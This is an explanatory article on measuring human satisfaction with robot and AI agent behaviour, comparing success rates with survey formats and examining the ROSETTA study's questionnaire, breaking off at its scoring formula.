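# Measuring satisfaction with an AI agent's behaviour by human survey

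## What is a satisfaction survey of an AI agent, and why use one?

A satisfaction survey of an AI agent is a fixed set of questions that people answer after seeing what the agent did. Researchers turn the answers into a score and report it alongside automated measurements. The method is most clearly useful for robots and other agents that act through a body. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues had people give instructions to a simulated robot arm that moves a ball between bins. After watching the arm place the ball, one person typed, "Can you try this exact move onto the other bin to the left?" A program built on large language models (AI systems that produce text and code) then rewrote the arm's training goal, and the arm trained again. The person watched videos of the retrained arm, picked a favourite and answered whether the robot had taken up the part of the request that the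 earlier video lacked, whether it contradicted any part of the request, and whether they were more satisfied than last time. Over 116 requests, people were more satisfied than before 86% of the time.

An *embodied agent* is an AI system that acts through a real or simulated body. Its *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose actions, and a *rollout* is one run of that policy from start to finish. The videos in the example show rollouts. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried many actions and shifted towards those that earned more reward. A *reward function*, here a piece of code, sets how much reward each outcome earns. The *rater* is the person who answers the survey, and *satisfaction* is a person's judgement of how well what happened matches what they wanted.

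The usual measurement by computer is the *success rate*, the share of rollouts that meet a success condition written in code. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots from video, gives a plain definition. Rollout *i* scores *s*ᵢ = 1 if the condition holds at any moment of the run, and *s*ᵢ = 0 if it never does. Over *N* rollouts,

success rate = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

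In that paper, *N* is typically 20 in simulation and 10 on a real robot. An arm that meets the condition in 17 of 20 rollouts has a success rate of 85%.

### What a success rate leaves out

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call success rate the dominant metric in robot learning and criticise papers for often reporting it with little or no explanation of the criteria behind it. Most of the problems come from those criteria. Somebody has to turn "the other bin to the left" into a test on coordinates, and small mistakes are possible. Under the *SOLE-R1* rule, a ball that enters the bin and bounces out could count as a success, because it only has to be inside for a moment. Other tests check only the final state of the scene. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, their survey of roughly 150 methods for judging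 robot behaviour, that a run can pass such a test exactly and still fail the task. Any mistake a programmer makes in writing a test affects every comparison that relies on it.

The gap can be much wider in the ball example because the language models also wrote the success condition. Srivastava and colleagues describe a common failure in which someone phrases a request in an unusual way, and the program mostly ignores it and returns the old reward function with a few edits. The arm then learns the old task well, so its success rate is high even though the person didn't get what they asked for. On the *ROSETTA* project page, the researchers therefore treat success rate as evidence that training could reach the coded goal, but not that the goal matched the request.

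A person can also prefer a policy with a low success rate. One person wanted the arm to push the ball along the table to a spot next to the bin, without picking it up. This person chose a rollout from a policy with a success rate of zero, in which the arm pushes the ball gently and achieves very little. The policies with high success rates had picked the ball up and placed it. This person cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up, though Srivastava and colleagues admit that the wording of the request did not make this clear.

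Even a success condition that captures the goal correctly may not measure how the agent reaches it. *RoboEval* (2025) compared two policies, Pi-0.5 and ACT, on packing a box, and their success rates overlapped (0.54 ± 0.14 and 0.48 ± 0.14). But Pi-0.5 took a 4.6-metre path, compared with 1.7 metres for ACT, and its motion had four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A person watching both arms would be unlikely to judge them equal.

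A programmer can also write a test for how the agent does the task. *MOSS* (2026) reports a *guidance rate*, which counts a rollout only if it completes the task in the way requested. For any one kind of request, the guidance rate cannot exceed the success rate. If 18 of 20 rollouts finish the job and 12 of those do it as requested, the success rate is 90% and the guidance rate is 60%. Measuring this is an improvement on success rate alone, but someone has to know in advance which ways of doing the task people will ask for and how to recognise each one. People who talk freely to a robot do not limit themselves to a preset list of requests. For example, one rater in the *ROSETTA* study told the arm to "go slower, that's stressful to watch".

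### The case for asking people

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) assumes that only the human user knows the reward function, because it encodes that person's preferences about the task. The robot has to infer it from remarks such as "move farther from the stove". Srivastava and colleagues set up a similar problem in *ROSETTA*, where the quantity to maximise is *F*⁽ᵗ⁾, the person's satisfaction with the robot's behaviour at request number *t*. Earlier systems for writing reward code assumed a known, fixed measure of success, but nobody has a formula for *F*⁽ᵗ⁾, and it changes whenever the person wants something new. If this is right, asking the person is the most direct way available to measure their satisfaction.

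A survey also works for any task that a person can see and understand, whereas a coded test often needs the exact position of an object. A physics simulator records that position, but a real robot can only estimate it through its cameras, and Wan and colleagues conclude that such tests are confined to simulation. Surveys also let researchers compare methods that have no other common measure. The competing methods in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) trained towards different objectives, and their training rewards could not be compared, so the researchers had people rate the final behaviours on one scale.

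Human surveys take time and money. Wan and colleagues find that, across the whole field, the cheaper and more frequent a source of verdicts is, the less you can learn about the task from a high score. They place human judgement at the expensive end and describe it as closest to the intended task, though sometimes subjective or inconsistent.

### Four judgements that are easy to confuse

People use "the users liked it" for at least four different findings. For the ball example they come apart like this:

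| Finding | A question that would get at it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with one behaviour | How satisfied are you with what the arm did? | Whether some other behaviour would have pleased you more |
| Preference between two behaviours | Which of these two videos is better? | Whether either one is any good |
| Report of completion | Is the ball in the left-hand bin? | Whether you like how it got there |
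| Longer-term interests | Are you better off, over months, for having this arm? | Nearly everything about this particular rollout |

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the differences matter in practice. Evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and ran pairs of policies on real robot arms, without knowing which policy was which. After each pair, they scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred, and wrote down why. In one session the task was to push a cup, but both policies picked it up instead. The evaluator preferred the policy that then returned to its starting pose over the one that kept grabbing at the cup. A ranking based on such preferences would count this as a win, even though the policy got the task wrong. In another session, both policies took an object out of a bowl, which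 qualified both for full marks. The evaluator preferred the one that set the object down beside the bowl, because that was more natural.

Preference and progress disagreed in 11% of all comparisons. That includes cases where the two policies had equal progress scores and the evaluator still preferred one, as with the bowl, so evaluators favoured the less successful robot in fewer than 11% of comparisons. Preference and progress agreed in the other 89%, as one would expect if people mostly like the robot that gets further with the job.

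Longer-term interests are the exception, because no question about a single video can measure them. They cover whatever is good for the person over time, such as safety, money and not having to redo the work next week. A rater can be delighted by how fast a robot arm moves and never notice how close it swings to the stove. Task completion doesn't measure these interests either. Wan and colleagues report that, in the benchmarks that check a safety property separately from task success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

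### Users and observers

A *user* judges help that an agent gave them, while an *outside observer* judges help that it gave, or was meant to give, to somebody else. Both can answer the same questions, but they have different information. For example, "the other bin to the left" could mean the viewer's left or the arm's left. The person who typed it knows which, but an observer has only the words to go on.

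For this reason, the *ROSETTA* researchers treat the satisfaction of the person who made the request as their gold standard, and they kept the same person through each chain of up to four requests. These people were users only in a limited sense, because the researchers hired them through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and the robot arm existed only in a simulator. They expressed their own wishes, but the outcome did not affect their own kitchens.

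The raters in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* were only observers. They read a description of the task, watched four videos in random order and rated each with a whole number from 1 to 5, based on whether the robot did what the description called for and how well it moved. The *RoboArena* evaluators were somewhere between observers and users. They wrote the instruction and stood by the robot, but they were testing policies for a ranking and did not personally need the task done.

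The user is not always the better judge. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the success criteria and a *different* person do the judging, because this reveals ambiguities. A judge who cannot fill the gaps from private knowledge is an advantage when testing whether a robot meets a public standard. The *ROSETTA* practice serves a different purpose, which is to find out whether one person got what they wanted, and for that the person's private knowledge is what needs to be measured.

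### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example from their own work, in which three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated, moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the run a failure and the third called it a success. When raters disagree like this, a score depends partly on who the raters are.

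*Validity* is how far a measure supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, and agreement among raters does not guarantee it. Suppose the three raters had used the criterion "The robot poured the ice into the sink", which Kress-Gazit and colleagues give as an example of a weak one. All three could have said yes while the cup lay on its side. Their answers would be perfectly reliable, and valid as evidence about where the ice went, but poor evidence that the robot does the job as its owner wants. The researchers recommend requiring that all the ice is in the sink and the cup is back on the table, upright.

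Satisfaction surveys can fail on either count, and readers often cannot tell how badly. Researchers regularly test automatic judges of robot behaviour against human judges, but Wan and colleagues find that they report the humans' error rate far less often than the rate of agreement. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that human input can be noisy and incomplete, so they also report the success rate and robotics experts' assessment of the reward code.

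### Where the questions come from

Other fields used this kind of questionnaire before robotics did. Companies survey customers to learn how to make products more appealing, and by the early 1980s researchers in business computing were doing much the same with users of office systems. James Bailey and Sammy Pearson (1983), in *Development of a Tool for Measuring and Analyzing Computer User Satisfaction*, asked users to judge 39 qualities of a system, such as accuracy and timeliness. Users rated each quality on four scales for how good it was and a fifth for how important it was, giving 195 answers per person. Blake Ives, Margrethe Olson and Jack Baroudi (1983), in *The Measurement of User Information Satisfaction*, thought such a long form would lose respondents, and those who finish a long form may differ from those who give up. Their version has 13 qualities with two scales each, or 26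 answers.

Fixed lists of qualities also go out of date as the technology changes. Mullany, Tan and Gallupe later avoided this with a questionnaire in which users name the qualities that matter. The survey in the ball example has the same advantage, whether or not it derives from theirs, because raters judge the robot against their own last request. The idea that satisfaction depends on what a person expected beforehand also came from customer research, and McKinney, Yoon and Zahedi applied it to websites in 2002. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge at least one business source, citing a business periodical's article on open and closed survey questions for the questions that put a number on satisfaction.

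William Doll and Gholamreza Torkzadeh (1988), in *The Measurement of End-User Computing Satisfaction*, studied people's opinions of a specific application they use. In robot surveys, however, respondents often answer the same sort of question about a robot they have never used and have only watched on a screen.

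## What can yes/no, three-way and Likert questions each measure?

A researcher has to decide what a question is about before deciding how many answers to offer. A *descriptive* question asks for a fact about the rollout, such as "Did the robot do what you asked?" An *evaluative* question asks for the rater's verdict, such as "Are you satisfied?" Anyone who watches the same video can check a descriptive answer, at least when the request was clear, but only the rater can check an evaluative one. If the survey has only the evaluative question, the researcher can't tell a rater who hated how the arm slammed the ball into the correct bin from one who was dissatisfied because the ball went into the wrong bin.

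Researchers also choose between asking about a level ("How satisfied are you?") and asking about a change ("Are you more satisfied than last time?"). Srivastava and colleagues asked about change in the ball example. Three yeses in a row mean that the person thinks the arm keeps improving, but they may still think it is poor if it started out terrible. Someone whose satisfaction stays the same has to answer no, whether they are delighted or miserable.

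Another way to measure change is to ask about the level twice and subtract, which works badly with few options. Suppose a person's opinion rises from 1 to 3 on a five-point scale, but they only call themselves satisfied from 4 upwards. They answer no to a yes/no question both times, so the measured change is zero. Dolnicar, Grün and Leisch (2011) generally favour yes/no questions in *Quick, simple and reliable*, but hold that tracking change within one person logically requires more than two options. Subtracting also doubles the error variance, from σ² for each rating to 2σ² for the difference, if the ratings' random errors are independent. Asking about change directly avoids the subtraction, but the answer depends on how well the rater remembers the earlier video.

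### What each format records

A rater answers a *binary question*, which has two possible answers, by comparing their opinion with a private threshold. The researcher learns which side of the threshold the opinion falls on, but not how far from it or where the threshold is. Two raters with identical opinions can give opposite answers if one says yes to anything tolerable and the other only to something good. Little information is lost if the question is about a fact with two states, such as whether the ball is in the bin.

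A *ternary question* has three ordered answers, and the meaning of the middle one depends on the labels. A middle answer between "no" and "yes" usually means "partly", which suits a request with several parts. If someone asks the arm to go slower and further left, and it only slows down, neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate. A middle answer between "dissatisfied" and "satisfied" means that the rater leans neither way, and one between "less" and "more" means that nothing changed. The rater can't say how strongly they feel with any of these labels, so mild approval and delight get the same answer.

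A *Likert item* is one question answered on an ordered row of points, often five or seven. It is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced the method in 1932. Strictly, a Likert item is a statement that people agree or disagree with, but robotics papers often use the term more loosely. The answer records which side the rater is on and how strongly. Statisticians call such answers *ordinal*, meaning that the points have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, a review of questionnaires in human-robot interaction research, point out that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" need not equal the step from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". Anyone who averages the answers assumes that the steps are equal.

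### How the summary can change the winner

Suppose ten people rate each of two agents from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), with 3 meaning neither. Agent A gets six 4s and four 1s. Agent B gets five 3s and five 5s. A researcher counts ratings of 4 and 5 as satisfied.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or not | 60% satisfied | 50% satisfied | A |
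| Mean | (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.8 | (5 × 3 + 5 × 5) / 10 = 4.0 | B |
| Dissatisfied, neutral, satisfied | 40%, 0%, 60% | 0%, 50%, 50% | Depends how much dislike matters |
| Median (the middle of the sorted answers) | 4 | 4 | Neither |

The three-way summary shows where the disagreement comes from. The yes/no summary puts the four people who strongly disliked A in the same group as the five who had no strong feelings about B. Nobody disliked B. But the three-way summary doesn't show that B's satisfied raters all chose 5, while A's all chose 4.

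The satisfied share and the mean are the same calculation with different values for the points. For the mean, the five points are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. For the satisfied share, they are worth 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so only the step from 3 to 4 matters. A's lead on the satisfied share depends entirely on where the researcher puts that step. If 3 also counts as satisfied, B leads by 100% to 60%, and if only 5 counts, B leads by 50% to 0%. B's lead on the mean is much less sensitive to the values chosen. If the other three steps are equal, A would overtake B only if the step from 3 to 4 were more than 13 times as large as each of them.

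The mean is still not the right summary for every purpose. If people will keep an agent they rate 4 or 5 and return one they rate lower, A's 60% is the number that matters to the seller. If an unhappy user is likely to get hurt or break something, the four ratings of 1 matter more.

A yes/no question might also give a different result from a five-point item cut in two afterwards. B's five neutral raters would have to answer yes or no, and if two of them said yes, B would lead by 70% to 60%. Dolnicar and colleagues asked 148 Australian students whether 11 descriptions, such as "greasy" and "yummy", applied to six fast-food chains. The students answered yes or no, then answered the same questions a week later on a six-point scale. For each student, the researchers found the cut on the six-point scale that best matched the yes/no answers. The cut was in the middle for 88 students (59%). For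 another 31, "applies a little bit" matched a no, and for 19, "does rather not apply" matched a yes. A researcher who cuts everybody's answers at the same point therefore puts the cut in the wrong place for many of them.

### How much information one answer can carry

A single answer to a question with *k* options can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. The limit is 1 bit for a yes/no question, 1.58 for a three-way question and 2.32 for a five-point Likert question. A five-point answer could therefore convey more information than two yes/no answers.

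Raters seldom reach these limits, because they don't use all the options equally often. If a share *p*ᵢ of raters choose option *i*, the average information per answer is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ),

which equals log₂ *k* only when all the shares are the same. If 90% of raters say yes, a yes/no answer carries 0.47 bits. In the example above, the answers about A carry 0.97 bits and the answers about B carry 1 bit, because in each case the raters used only two of the five points.

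The formula also counts variation in answers that has nothing to do with the agent. Suppose opinions are evenly split, but raters tick the wrong box one time in ten because they are tired or misread the question. A yes/no answer then carries only 0.53 bits of information about the rater's real opinion. Slips are more likely on a scale with many points, because neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, warn that offering more alternatives than people can distinguish is likely to introduce new measurement error.

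Researchers disagree about when adding response options stops helping. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, describe a 1960 estimate that people convey the most information with more than 20 options, and a 1970 estimate that having more than six or seven adds little.

### Experiments on the number of points

Preston and Colman ran one of the more thorough experiments. They asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited recently. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, using scales with each number of options from 2 to 11, and also by writing a number from 0 to 100. The order of these versions was random for each person. One to three weeks later, 129 of the 149 people filled in the whole questionnaire again.

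In the table below, test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions. Validity is the correlation between a person's combined score on the five aspects and their separate overall rating of the shop or restaurant. The last row is the average rating, out of 100, of how adequately the format let people express their feelings.

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 101 |
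|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Validity | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Lets people express feelings | 17.8 | 40.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.3 |

Preston and Colman conclude that two, three and four options are clearly the worst, and they recommend seven, nine or ten. Their statistical tests support only part of this. Test-retest reliability was significantly lower with two options than with six to ten, and with three options than with six to eleven. Five options did not differ significantly from any other number. None of the differences in validity, or in how consistent the five answers were with each other, were significant. People's opinions of the formats differed much more, and they really disliked being limited to yes or no.

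Surprisingly, the three-point format was slightly less reliable and valid than the two-point format in this experiment. This may be partly because Preston and Colman labelled only the two ends of each row, "very poor" and "very good", so the middle of the three-point row was just the number 2. A robot survey with the labels "no", "partly" and "yes" gives raters more guidance, but this experiment can't show how well those labels work.

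Another reason to be careful in applying the validity figures to robots is that they come from five answers added together. Five yes/no answers can add up to six different totals, so even the "two-option" score had some gradation. A survey that asks one yes/no question per video lacks this gradation and probably measures less well than the table suggests.

Lozano and colleagues similarly recommend four to seven response options, and Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine, with fewer if the survey is long or the task is demanding.

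### The case for yes or no

Others argue that the extra points are mostly wasted. Preston and Colman cite a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby, who compared scales of 2 to 19 points and found that the number of points made no difference to reliability or validity. Dolnicar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fast-food experiment. The students took an average of four minutes to give 66 yes/no answers and six minutes with the six-point scale. About 70% called the yes/no version easy, compared with 45% for the six-point version. The researchers also used each set of answers to map how the chains compare, as marketers often do with such data, and the two maps led to almost the same conclusions.

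The evidence on reliability is weaker than it looks. In a follow-up, some students answered the yes/no version twice and others answered the six-point version twice. In both groups, people who agreed the first time agreed again 88.9% of the time. But the researchers calculated the six-point figure after splitting the answers at the midpoint into yes and no, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra detail in a six-point answer is stable. The groups were also small, with 46 and 35 people, and some of the repeated agreement was to be expected, because almost everyone thinks that McDonald's is fattening and would say so both times.

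The two formats also matched much better for groups than for individuals. Each person's position on the map's three dimensions, calculated from the yes/no answers, explained only 37% to 49% of the variation in the positions calculated from the six-point answers. That is fine for a company that wants to know how its brand is doing, but a bigger problem for a survey like the one in *ROSETTA*, which is about one person at a time.

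Two of the same researchers later made a stronger claim in *One legacy of Mazanec* (Dolnicar and Leisch, 2012), which found that a yes/no format beat a seven-point format on stability, speed and agreement with a related measure taken at the same time. They gave each format to 100 people online, again asking about fast food. *Answer format effects revisited* (Dolnicar and Grün, 2005), an earlier comparison, found the same averages across formats but also that the best format depends on what the researcher wants to measure. This is a good reason not to assume that the fast-food results carry over to satisfaction with an AI agent, since "Is it greasy?" is a more descriptive question than "Are you satisfied?"

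The time saved by yes/no questions also matters less for robot videos. In the fast-food experiment, a yes/no answer took roughly 3.6 seconds and a six-point answer 5.5. If a rater has to watch a 20-second video before each answer, the yes/no format shortens the whole job by only about 7%. A few options are enough for descriptive questions and for group comparisons where only the share of satisfied people matters. For a single evaluative question about one rollout, five or seven labelled points add little time and keep differences that a researcher couldn't recover from coarser answers.

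### Whether to offer a middle option

Likert's original five-point row had "undecided" in the middle. Schrum and colleagues summarise the arguments for and against a middle option. Without one, people who have no opinion must pick a side they don't hold. Studies of similar scales have also found that a neutral option can improve reliability. However, the middle also attracts people who have an opinion but don't want to make the effort of working it out, which survey researchers call *satisficing*.

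Schrum and colleagues let the researcher decide whether to include a neutral option. In their example, many people won't know whether they trust a robot before they have met it, so a neutral option makes sense. After working with it, they should have formed a view, and the researcher may want to remove the option.

By that reasoning, a survey that people answer straight after a video could leave out the middle option, but this can distort the result. Half of Agent B's raters are neutral, and forcing them to choose could put B anywhere from 50% to 100% satisfied without any change in what they think. Preston and Colman's results also give little reason to expect that leaving out the middle would make answers more reliable. Only scales with an odd number of points have a middle, yet test-retest reliability rises smoothly from 0.91 for five points to 0.92 for six and 0.93 for seven. Preston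 and Colman did not design their experiment to test this, and their middle points had no label, so it is only weak evidence.

If the survey has no "can't tell" option, a neutral rater and one who couldn't see what happened because the arm was blocking the camera may both choose the middle answer. Dolnicar and colleagues note that earlier research on brand surveys recommended a "Don't know" option to improve reliability.

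### Agreeing with a statement or answering directly

Researchers commonly measure satisfaction either by asking people how far they agree with "I am satisfied with what the robot did", or by asking "How satisfied are you with what the robot did?" and offering answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The agree/disagree version is popular because the same answer options fit every statement in a questionnaire.

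One problem with asking people whether they agree with a statement is that some tend to agree with whatever they read, which is called *acquiescence*. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% also agreed when it was reworded to mean the opposite. These figures add up to 120%, which would be impossible if no one agreed with both versions. The simplest explanation is that about 20% of people agree with either version and the rest are evenly split.

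Raters who agree with everything would inflate a satisfaction score. If they make up a fraction *a* of raters, and a share *p* of the others are satisfied, the measured score is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. With *a* = 0.2, an agent that satisfies 60% of the others scores 68%, and one that satisfies 50% scores 60%, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 8. The ranking stays the same as long as both agents have the same proportion of these raters.

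Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees that "the robot moved at a good speed" may have found it too fast or too slow. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes how people answer an agree/disagree question. They have to understand the statement, work out which quality it is about, judge where they stand, and then translate that judgement into a level of agreement. A direct question removes the last step.

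They tested the two wordings in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of people in many European countries. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions and asked the same people about several topics in more than one format. The repeated questions let them estimate how much of the variation in answers came from people's opinions, how much from the format and how much from random error. Agree/disagree answers were of much lower quality. *The Choice of Response Scales*, Sociometric Research Foundation's summary of these and related experiments, reports that this held in most of the countries and that offering more than five points did not improve agree/disagree questions.

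Saris and colleagues acknowledge that earlier, smaller comparisons had mixed results, and that some leaned towards agree/disagree wording, but their design is stronger. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) reports that a major survey, the American National Election Study, has rewritten answer options to ask directly about the quality of interest. Direct wording is the safer default for a survey about an AI agent. Adding answer points is also more useful with direct wording, since extra points do not seem to fix an agree/disagree question.

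Some researchers instead keep the agree/disagree format and mix positive statements with negative ones, so that raters' tendency to agree cancels out. Schrum and colleagues don't recommend for or against this. Reversed statements can confuse people, and disagreeing with "the robot was clumsy" isn't quite the same as calling it graceful.

### One Likert item and a Likert scale

A *Likert scale* is a set of related questions, or items, whose answers add up to one score. People often use the term for a single question with five possible answers, which makes a survey sound more thorough than it is. Such a question is a "five-point item", whereas a "five-item scale" has five questions.

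Combining several items reduces random error because the errors partly cancel. If *k* items have independent errors of equal variance, their average has 1/*k* of the error variance of one item. Several items can also cover different sides of a complicated attitude. A survey of trust in a robot, for example, might cover whether it seems competent, whether it seems careful and whether people would leave it unsupervised.

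This only makes sense if the items belong together. The usual check is *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the answers to different items go together. When all items vary equally and have an average correlation *r* with one another,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Researchers typically treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable. But adding items raises alpha even when their average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.4, four items give an alpha of 0.73 and eight give 0.84. For this reason, Schrum and colleagues also recommend factor analysis, a statistical method for testing whether the items measure one thing or several.

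They then checked how well researchers follow such rules. They reviewed 110 full papers that used Likert-type questions at the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction from 2016 to 2019, and found only 3 that applied proper statistical tests to properly designed scales. Some of the mistakes were in the questionnaires:

- 29% of papers called a single item a Likert scale, and another 14% gave too little information to tell.
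- 37% had a flaw in design or validation, such as too few items or no report of Cronbach's alpha.
- 18% used fewer than four items to measure something complex.

Schrum and colleagues also found problems in how papers analysed their data. About 31% of papers reported means and standard deviations for single items, and 21% ran tests on single items that assume more than ordinal data, without checking for skewed answers or stating their assumptions. More than half didn't report checking the assumptions behind their tests. Another 11% tested several items for the same hypothesis without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to the papers in this last group that reported the necessary figures, an average of 40% of the results in each paper were no longer significant.

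The figure of 3 out of 110 sounds worse than it is. The standard is demanding, statisticians still dispute parts of it, and a paper can fail by leaving out a check that its data would have passed. Schrum and colleagues say clearly that they have not refuted any paper's conclusions, and they admit to making some of these mistakes in their own earlier work. Their suggestion to report the median for a single item also has a drawback. Agents A and B have the same median, so a reader who saw only that number would not learn that four people out of ten strongly disliked A. Reporting how many raters chose each point avoids the dispute and takes one line.

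They also recommend using at least four items for the complex attitudes that robot researchers usually study, and taking tested scales from earlier research where possible. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) provides a searchable collection of scales and a guide to choosing one. Schrum and colleagues cite marketing research which found that a single item is enough when the thing being rated is simple and concrete, such as how much someone likes a particular product. "How satisfied are you with where the arm put the ball?" is probably simple and concrete enough. A single item is not enough for "How satisfied are you with this robot?", because the answer mixes opinions of its speed, safety, manners and how often it gets the job done.

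## How does one published survey turn answers into a score?

The survey behind the ball example is a good one to examine because Srivastava and colleagues published the whole form and the scoring rule along with their results. They presented the work at a workshop in 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the ICLR abstract, they report "86% human satisfaction across 116 preferences", where a preference is a request that someone made to the robot.

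The 86% figure counts improvements on the previous video, and five people made all the requests, so it does not mean that 86% of people were satisfied. Several choices went into calculating the figure from the videos, and some of them raise it.

### From a remark to reward code

ROSETTA, the paper's system, turns a casual remark into reward code in three steps. First, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that reads images and text, rewrites the remark as a clear instruction, using images of the last rollout and the person's earlier requests. For example, one rater typed "no, get it to the center" after asking for the arm to start further back. GPT-4o had to infer that "it" meant the ball, that "no" criticised the performance, not the goal, and that the earlier request still stood. GPT-4o then plans the reward in stages, so that the arm gets some reward for each part of the task. Finally, o1-mini,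 another 2024 OpenAI model, writes the code and revises it in response to a series of checking questions, such as ones about geometry. Each revision produces a new *variant* of the reward function, and the researchers train the arm on up to three variants from each pass through the steps.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for measuring a robot's progress, warns that *reward code* of this kind can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour if the variables available to it omit something important about the task. A rater who watches the result can notice what the variables leave out.

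### Who rated what

The five Upwork raters made their requests in 35 chains, with one rater per chain. Twenty chains involved short tasks, such as pushing a ball to a target, in two simulated scenes. Each had four requests, for a total of 80. The other fifteen involved longer tasks, such as sorting fruit and balls into bins, in three scenes. Each had two or three requests, for a total of 36. For the longer tasks, the policy combined ready-made skills (pick, place and push) instead of controlling every small movement.

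Each chain starts with a video of the arm doing the original task. The videos last two to six seconds. The rater describes what happened and types a request. The researchers then train the arm on the new reward code, and the rater receives one or more new videos. The rater picks the best video, fills in a form about that video only, and makes the next request.

Each form took one to three minutes, but raters had up to 24 hours to respond, so a chain of four took two to four days. Raters comparing a new video with the previous one may therefore have last seen the earlier video the day before. Raters earned $20 for every eight requests or evaluations, or about $580 in total for the 116 requests and their evaluations. For a survey of this size, the waiting is probably a bigger obstacle than the raters' pay.

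The researchers also told raters not to comment on speed or ask for several goals at once, and to ask only about positions in long tasks. Raters did not always follow these rules, as the request to "go slower" shows. They were also told to accept some jitter in the arm's movements, unless they wanted to ask explicitly for it to stop. This is reasonable if jitter is a known side effect of the training method, but someone who has agreed to overlook jitter will probably give a higher rating than someone who hasn't. The 86% therefore comes from requests that mostly stayed within what the system could attempt, made by raters who knew about one of its faults in advance.

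### The form, question by question

The first question on the evaluation form is just the name of the chosen video. The others, slightly shortened, are:

| No. | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Did the robot incorporate your feedback that the previous video didn't meet? | No, some, yes |
| 3 | To what degree? | None, medium, high |
| 4 | Did it get worse on any of your feedback? | No, some, yes |
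| 5 | Did it change in ways you didn't ask for? | Yes, no |
| 6 | How much progress did it make on the goal you wanted? | 1 to 10 |
| 7 | How do you feel about the changes you didn't ask for? | Five points, from strongly dislike to strongly like |
| 8 | Was it already doing these things in the previous video? | Yes, no |
| 9 | Does its performance directly contradict your feedback? | Yes, no |
| 10 | Describe the changes you didn't ask for | Free text |
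| 11 | Are you more satisfied than with the previous video? | Yes, no |
| 12 | If yes, how much more satisfied? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely satisfied) |
| 13 | If no, how much more dissatisfied? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely dissatisfied) |
| 14 | How satisfied are you with the task overall, regardless of your feedback? | 1 to 5 (very satisfied) |

Questions 2 and 4 work well together because raters often mix praise with a new request, as in "Great job no longer jittering" followed by a request to carry the ball somewhere else. If the arm does this but starts jittering again, the rater can answer yes to question 2 and "some" to question 4. A single question about whether the robot followed the feedback would not record the two results separately.

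Question 3 covers a different case from question 2. The middle answer to question 2 means that the robot met some *parts* of the request. A request for the ball to spin has only one part, so if the ball spins a little, "medium" on question 3 is the better description.

Question 6, which asks about progress, has two problems. First, the printed instructions send raters who answer yes to question 5 to question 7, and those who answer no to question 11, so nobody following them would reach question 6. The online form may have shown questions 5 and 6 on the same page, in which case raters did answer both. Second, the scale is labelled "Did the goal fully" at 1 and "The robot did something you didn't ask for" at 10, but a rater who reads only the question would expect 10 to mean the most progress. None of the published scores uses question 6.

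The skip instructions matter more for question 9, about contradiction, because only raters who reported an unrequested change would see it. Suppose someone asks the arm to stop picking up the ball, but it picks up the ball exactly as before. Nothing has changed, so the rater answers no to question 5 and skips question 9, even though the arm did the opposite of what they asked. This is likely in practice, since a common failure of ROSETTA is to return the old reward function with a few edits. A count of contradictions from this form would miss many of these cases. Moving question 9 before question 5 would fix this.

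Question 14 is the only one about the *level* of satisfaction, and it's a pity that the published scores leave it out.

### From two answers to one number

The headline percentage uses only question 11, which has no "same" option. The new video can easily be rated better than the previous one, because the rater made the request after watching the previous video, so the arm in it was not acting on that request. Even a clumsy attempt in the new video may be enough for a yes.

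The *satisfaction score* combines question 11 with the follow-up in question 12 or 13. Let *a* be the follow-up answer, from 1 to 5. Srivastava and colleagues subtract 1, so that the answers run from 0 to 4, and make the result negative if the rater said no:

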